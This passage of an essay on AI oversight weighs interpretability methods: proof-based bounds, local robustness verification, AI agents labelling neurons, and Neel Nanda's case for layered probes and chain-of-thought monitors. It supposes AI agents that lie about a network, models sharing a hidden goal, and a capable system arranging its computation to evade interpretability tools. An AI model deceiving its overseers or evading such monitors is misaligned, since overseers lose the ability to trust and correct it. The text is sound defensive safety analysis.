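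*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends proofs of this kind for judging explanations, because a program turns the explanation into a worst-case limit on the network's performance. If the explanation is wrong, the limit will be weak but still true. An overseer can therefore accept an explanation from someone she doesn't trust, as long as she can check the proof.

Somebody still has to find the explanation. Yavuz could test every subset of 12 neurons because there were only 4,096, but each extra neuron doubles that number. For GPT-2 XL, it would have more than 92,000 digits. A clever program might find the right subset without trying them all, but *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) shows that many versions of the task are intractable, meaning that, on standard assumptions, no program can solve them efficiently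 for every network. The networks that people train may be easier than the worst cases. But an overseer can't rely on a program that usually finds a circuit quickly to rule out other circuits.

### Guarantees close to one input

Most formal verification of neural networks proves only that an answer will stay the same if the input changes slightly. This guarantee covers infinitely many inputs, and nobody has to understand the network to obtain it.

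Suppose a network gives a road sign a "stop" score of 3x₁ + x₂ and a "60 km/h" score of x₁ + 2x₂. For the input (0.8, 0.4), the scores are 2.8 and 1.6. If each input value can change by up to 0.1, the "stop" score is at least 3 × 0.7 + 0.3 = 2.4, and the "60 km/h" score is at most 0.9 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.9. So no change of that size can make "60 km/h" win.

If each number can change by 0.2, "stop" still always scores higher than "60 km/h", by at least 0.6, but the same method can no longer guarantee the answer. It gives a lowest "stop" score of 2.0 and a highest "60 km/h" score of 2.2. These come from different worst cases, which can't both happen because x₁ can't be 0.6 and 1.0 at the same time. Better methods keep track of such connections between the scores, but they take more computing.

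Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, try to focus this effort on the most dangerous mistakes. They point out that mistaking a stop sign for a "no passing" sign is much less dangerous than mistaking it for a 60 km/h sign. The user of their method, ViTaX, specifies which mistake to check. The program ranks the pixels by how strongly they affect that mistake, then searches for the largest group of top-ranked pixels that can all change by up to a given amount without the dangerous answer scoring as high as the correct one. Each test of a group covers every combination of changes within that limit.

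The guarantee applies only to one photograph and to changes in the chosen pixels. It doesn't cover the same sign in snow or from another angle, and it doesn't rule out the answer changing to "no passing". Wang and colleagues tested ViTaX on handwritten characters, traffic signs and a task with numerical outputs, and they say that formal verification takes a lot of computation. An overseer of a small network with one narrow task could use such a method to rule out particular mistakes on particular images. It would be little help with a language model's hidden goal, because the overseer has no list of the relevant inputs and no exact description of the mistake.

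### Giving the reading to AI agents

AI agents could make the reading time manageable. If an agent also takes five minutes per neuron, a thousand agents could describe all of GPT-2 XL's neurons in about 26 hours. Another AI model can test the descriptions, as in the study by Tigges and colleagues. A person can then read the test scores, search the descriptions for worrying words and check a sample herself.

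Suppose the agents report that none of the 307,200 neurons is harmful, and she checks 500 of these verdicts and agrees with them all. She can be 95% confident that at most 0.6% of the verdicts are wrong, which again allows up to about 1,840 harmful neurons. Her check establishes no more than it would have without the agents, so any further confidence has to come from trusting them.

The overseer can test how far to trust the agents by planting faults. If someone secretly adds 300 harmful neurons to copies of the network and the agents find them all, she can be 95% confident that they miss fewer than about 1% of faults like those. They may still miss many faults of other kinds. She can also compare two groups of agents. Suppose one group finds 20 harmful neurons, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second group found half of the first group's neurons, which suggests that it finds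 about half of all harmful neurons, so there are probably about 30 in total. The groups have found 25 between them, which leaves about five undiscovered. This estimate assumes that the groups make independent mistakes, and it will be too low if both overlook the same subtle neurons, perhaps because their underlying models learned from similar text.

She would also have to trust the agents' method. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons exert most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, so it makes sense to concentrate on these strong activations when the aim is to understand ordinary text. If she concluded from the descriptions that nothing harmful is there, she would be assuming that nothing harmful works through weaker activations, or through strong ones on text that the agents never tried.

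The agents might also be dishonest. If they run on a model related to the one under examination, both models could have learned the same hidden goal in training. One commenter on Nanda's post worried that even a method that worked 99.999% of the time would create new risks by delegating parts of oversight. Proofs would reduce this problem, because an agent's false explanation of a network would only weaken the guarantee. So far, researchers have such proofs only for very simple networks.

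Agents would be particularly useful if a model keeps changing. An overseer's conclusions apply to the weights she examined, and another commenter expected future systems to keep learning after release, which would soon make any interpretation outdated. Someone suggested in reply that developers who could afford continual training could also afford to repeat the interpretation regularly.

### Nanda's case for several imperfect safeguards

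Nanda used to believe that looking inside models was the only realistic way to make safeguards for powerful AI highly reliable. By May 2025 he had come to think that current kinds of research, whether they study a model's internals or its behaviour, will not produce highly reliable ways to evaluate or monitor superintelligent systems, meaning systems far more capable than people.

Nanda accepts that a deceptive system would probably find it harder to fake its internal computation than its answers. But he says people who make this argument often hold behavioural tests to a much stricter standard than interpretability. Interpretability tools also miss things, and researchers have no complete, correct account of a model against which to measure how much they have understood. Models seem to contain some tidy mechanisms and a long tail of odd rules and partly learned patterns. Nanda guesses that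 important abilities such as deception belong to the tidy part, but says he can't be sure. A very capable system might also learn to arrange its computation so that the tools can't read it.

One commenter proposed a way round proving a negative. If researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could switch off the rest, and it would not matter what that part contained. For GPT-2 XL, that would mean switching off about 300 neurons. The idea is clever because removing a possible danger is easier than proving that it isn't there. But one reply pointed out that explanations so far account for perhaps 20–50% of the small parts of models that they try to explain. Another suggested that many things that make sense separately could combine into something nobody expected, the same worry as with the socks.

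Another commenter thought that an overseer only has to know whether deception is increasing or decreasing from one model to the next, because a model that is already close to having the right goals will either fake them or help people improve its successors. This would be easier than finding every harmful mechanism, but it would still require a measure of deception that the model couldn't evade and that kept the same meaning from one generation to the next.

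Nanda recommends combining several safeguards that fail in different ways. Probes take little enough compute to run on every request, and when one fires it can trigger a check that takes more, such as another AI model reading the chain of thought. Researchers can use a model's internals to make it less aware that it is being tested, which makes behavioural tests more informative. They can also investigate strange behaviour and confirm their explanation by other means, as they did with the answers in Russian.

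If three safeguards each catch 90% of deceptive actions and their failures are independent, all three miss the same action only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the time. Together they catch 99.9%, which is roughly what Nanda means by high reliability. But if 5% of deceptive actions are of a kind that none of the three can detect, they can't catch more than 95%, and a fourth safeguard with the same weakness wouldn't raise that limit. A method for looking inside a model can therefore be worth having even if it is less accurate than a behavioural test, provided it catches cases the test misses. Nanda's preference for reading the chain of thought depends on models continuing to write their reasoning down, which several commenters doubted.

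He has kept to this position since. He told the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes" because such a simple technique works. In a passage quoted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he no longer expects interpretability to guarantee that a system isn't deceptive, but he doesn't expect anything else to either. In December 2025, in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he said his team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer models completely and turned to problems where it could measure success on current models.

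### Whether the whole is easier than the parts

Cammarata draws almost the opposite lesson from his work on neurons. He compares a network to a crossword, where each answer makes the rest easier. As thezvi quotes him, understanding a whole network may therefore be easier than understanding only the parts people care about most. Someone who looks directly for "deception" might miss the smaller mechanisms that contribute to it, but a complete map would include them.

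If he is right, the reading-time calculation is too pessimistic. Suppose the first tenth of GPT-2 XL's neurons take five minutes each, and the rest take one minute each because their neighbours already have labels. The total falls from 25,600 hours to about 7,200. A complete map would also allow checks that a random sample doesn't. If a neuron is labelled "ships" but strongly affects only neurons about music, the label should be checked again. Few neurons in a random sample of 500 would have strong connections to each other, so such mistakes would be much harder to notice.

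A crossword has one intended solution, though, whereas Méloux and colleagues found many explanations that fitted the same small network. A crossword solver can also see which squares are still empty, but a neuron's entry on the map can look finished when it lists only one of the neuron's roles. The missing role may appear only in rare situations, like the Colorado neuron's response to tornadoes.

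The map is also far from complete. Cammarata estimates that about 70% of GPT-2 XL's neurons have one main meaning, which would leave roughly 92,000 that do not. He presents his essay as a working hypothesis and calls the idea that such a map might be most of what people need "highly speculative". Researchers could test part of this hypothesis by recording whether neurons take less time to explain as the map fills in, and whether the finished parts reveal faults that someone has secretly planted elsewhere in the network.
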